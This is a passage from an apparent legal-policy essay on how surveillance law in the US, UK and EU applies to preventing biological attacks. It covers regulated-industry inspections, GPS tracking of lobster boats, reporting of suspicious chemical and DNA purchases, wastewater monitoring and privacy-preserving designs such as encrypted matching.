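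Britain has a similar law. Laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens, and police can demand the names of people with access. Article 8 of the European Convention protects business premises as well as homes, but the European Court of Human Rights said in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) that states may have more freedom to intrude on business premises. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about speed cameras, which monitor only people engaged in a risky activity.

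Because the American doctrine depends on people choosing a regulated business, a government could not extend it to everyone. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to treat all businesses engaged in interstate commerce as closely regulated. Inspecting someone who grows bacteria in a spare room is harder to justify. The state could require a license for the work and make inspections a condition, but the Court's cases on regulated industries concern business premises, and it protects homes more strongly. State constitutions can also be stricter. In 1992 New York's highest court relied on the state's constitution to reject the exception the Supreme Court had applied in *New York v. Burger*.

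### Boats that report their position every minute

A recent case about lobster boats involved constant electronic monitoring, unlike the occasional visits to Burger's junkyard. Since 2023, Maine has required lobster fishermen with federal permits to carry a GPS device that records their boat's position once a minute. The device must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even at the dock or on a family outing. Maine wanted the data to manage lobster stocks and help protect whales from fishing lines.

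The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Maine's rule on tracking lobster boats in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the fishermen had conceded in the lower court that lobstering was closely regulated. The judges then applied the *Burger* conditions and held that Maine had to show a need for searches without warrants, but did not have to choose the least intrusive method. They also thought that "mindless tracking devices" reduced the risk of abuse, because no official decides whom to track. The devices send only the time and the boat's position.

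On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves about 1,200 fishermen subject to tracking, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). The refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling.

The libertarian Cato Institute, in *Thompson v. Wilson*, warned that any agency could now copy Maine and impose continuous tracking "with no judicial oversight and no endpoint". The worry is reasonable for people in regulated trades. A government could cite the ruling to defend sensors that continuously record when someone opens a pathogen freezer. The ruling would do less to support cameras and microphones in the laboratory, because the judges stressed how little the boat trackers record.

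Other courts may not follow the First Circuit. The Fifth Circuit (2023) struck down a similar federal rule for charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. It ruled mainly that Congress had not authorized the tracking, but it also found that charter fishing was not closely regulated and objected to tracking boats "every hour of every day forever". It warned judges against defining an industry too broadly. By that reasoning, strict regulation of laboratories that hold Ebola would not make every biology laboratory closely regulated.

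### Reporting suspicious purchases

A state can also monitor the sale of dangerous materials. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs. Members of the public need a license from their country to buy the most dangerous ones, such as hydrogen peroxide, above set strengths. Sellers must ask business customers for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, and keep these details for 18 months.

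Sellers must also report suspicious transactions, for example when a customer can't explain what a chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers have 24 hours to report the transaction and may refuse it, according to a summary from the European Parliament. Online marketplaces must also report such transactions.

These rules cover every buyer of certain chemicals, but they are easier to justify than watching every shopper. The records concern one kind of purchase and, like air passenger records, reveal little about the rest of a person's life. The state learns about most buyers only if it asks to inspect the records. When a seller reports someone, it is because of something that person did.

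Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can run similar checks, comparing the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and verifying that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of research funding under a 2023 executive order, which a new order revoked in 2025. Under the earlier funding rules, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

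A new U.S. DNA screening policy again covers people who receive federal grants but not other buyers, and only Congress can close that gap, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in June (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Many in the industry also want binding rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want to sell in the United States. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide duty to screen in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, but it is unclear how far lawmakers have got with it.

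A funding condition raises few Fourth Amendment problems, because DNA companies do the screening and researchers can avoid the condition by turning down the money. A law that forced the companies to screen all orders and report matches would raise more. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules, so a DNA company screening orders under such a law might also count as the government's agent.

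The government would still have a good defense. Customers send a company the sequence because they want it made, so they disclose it much more deliberately than phone users disclose their movements. *Chatrie* was about location data and did not abolish the older rule on business records.

### Named suspects and chosen places

All the legal systems covered here allow close surveillance of people whom the authorities have good reason to suspect. Such surveillance can be preventive, because preparing an attack is often a crime. American federal law, for example, forbids possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Police who have evidence of this can get a warrant before anyone has released the agent. To tap the suspect's phone, they must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. A wiretap order lasts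 up to 30 days, and a judge can extend it.

Reports from sellers can supply some of the evidence. A strange order for DNA may not amount to probable cause, but it gives police a reason to ask questions, and the answers may justify a warrant. Germany's Constitutional Court requires facts about a particular person before police may treat a danger as identifiable, and a reported purchase is such a fact.

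In the EU, a state may also order companies to store traffic and location data for particular groups or places. The Court of Justice explained in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022) that a state may choose areas by their average rate of serious crime, even without evidence that anyone is planning a crime there. It may also choose places many people pass through, such as airports and railway stations. Once police are investigating a serious crime, they can order companies to preserve data the companies already hold, including data about people who are not suspects, such as the victim's contacts.

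A government that chose areas by their crime rate could set the threshold so low that the areas together covered most of the country. The crime hotspots in London's face recognition policy nearly do this for the city. A court would then have to decide whether the retention was still targeted. Live face recognition may also be allowed for particular suspects and specific threats, within the AI Act's narrow exceptions.

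### Testing air and sewage

The law leaves the most room for monitoring that identifies nobody. Since 2003, the US government's BioWatch program has sampled the air in major cities for dangerous pathogens. Many countries began testing sewage for the coronavirus in 2020, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to set up systems to monitor urban wastewater for public health threats. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) discuss US biological monitoring systems that would be continuously ready.

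A sewage sample from a treatment plant that serves 100,000 people shows that a virus is present, but not who has it. EU data protection law does not apply to information that cannot be linked to an identifiable person. In the United States, nobody could plausibly claim a privacy interest in a whole city's mixed sewage. A government can therefore collect these samples everywhere, indefinitely and without suspecting anybody, which it cannot do with recordings of people.

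Sewage sampling reveals more about individuals as the group gets smaller. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in one dormitory's sewage, tested the 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two who were infected. A sample from a single house's pipe would reveal information about that household, which in Europe could be sensitive health data. American police might argue that the residents had thrown the sewage away, since the Supreme Court allows police to search trash left at the curb. But the heat in *Kyllo* had also left the house, and the Court still protected what it revealed about the inside.

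Samples can also contain human DNA that the authorities were not looking for. In 2023, researchers led from the University of Florida reported recovering human DNA from water, footprints in sand and the air of occupied rooms, some of it detailed enough to reveal ancestry and disease risks. A program that stored or sequenced this DNA would no longer be anonymous. A legislature could prevent that by requiring laboratories to test only for listed pathogens and destroy the rest of each sample.

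An anonymous alarm may also lead police to search an innocent person. In 2002, two New York doctors reported that police had twice strip-searched one of their patients in the Manhattan subway after he set off radiation detectors. He had recently taken radioactive iodine for a thyroid disease. The detectors had not identified anyone, but the police still needed a legal basis to stop and search him.

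### Encrypted matching and locked identities

Some researchers want to redesign surveillance so that it reveals only what it has to. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues call this "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). In their framework, software can analyze data that nobody can read and reveal only the agreed answer. Outsiders can check that the data and the result are genuine. The system also sets whose agreement is needed before anyone uses the data for something else.

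One method, encrypted matching, lets two parties find the entries their lists share without seeing the rest of each other's lists. SecureDNA, a Swiss nonprofit, screens DNA orders in a similar way. A company can check an order without revealing the sequence to SecureDNA or receiving a list of dangerous sequences that someone could misuse.

Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed something similar for police in 2014. The FBI had collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near several bank robberies to find the phones that kept reappearing. The researchers' design would require several agencies to work together to decrypt anything, and would reveal only the numbers that appeared at several of the scenes.

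A camera network could use the same idea to release identities only after an alert. It would encrypt faces as it recorded them and split the key between the police and a court. Officers could watch an anonymous clip, but would need the court's help to identify the people in it.

These designs answer some legal objections much better than others:

| Objection | What the design can do | Does it answer the objection? |
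|---|---|---|
| Officials could look up anyone's past | Divide the key among independent bodies | Largely |
| Officers would see innocent people's data | Reveal only matches | Largely for exact matches; much less for software that judges behavior |
| A later government could search for something else | Log every search and make changes to the target visible | Partly, since a new law could still permit the change |
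| The state collects everyone's data | Encrypt it and delete it sooner | Not in Europe; undecided in the United States |
| Most people have done nothing suspicious | Nothing | No |

Divided keys would help most in the United States. The majority in *Chatrie* worried that police could look up people's movements at will, and police could not do that if they needed a judge to open the records. But Google had also withheld names at first in that case, and the Court still found that a search had occurred. Judges who consider tower dumps unlawful because they start with everyone's records might reject the encrypted version too.

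European courts are clearer about collection, which they count as an interference even if the state hides people's names until later. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that data without names may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This might help a contractor that runs encrypted matching without a key, but not the state, because the system is only useful to it if someone can eventually identify people.

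Technical safeguards can only partly prevent misuse. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare users' photos with known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to its cloud storage, and reveal nothing to the company until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list. Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A preventive regime that searched for weapons would face the same objection, and its designers could not rule out that a future legislature would want to search for something else.

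Where surveillance is otherwise lawful, governments may find it hard to refuse these designs. EU law already requires police to build data protection into their systems, taking account of cost and available technology. If an encrypted system could do the same job, a government would struggle to show that it needed one that let officers see everybody's data.
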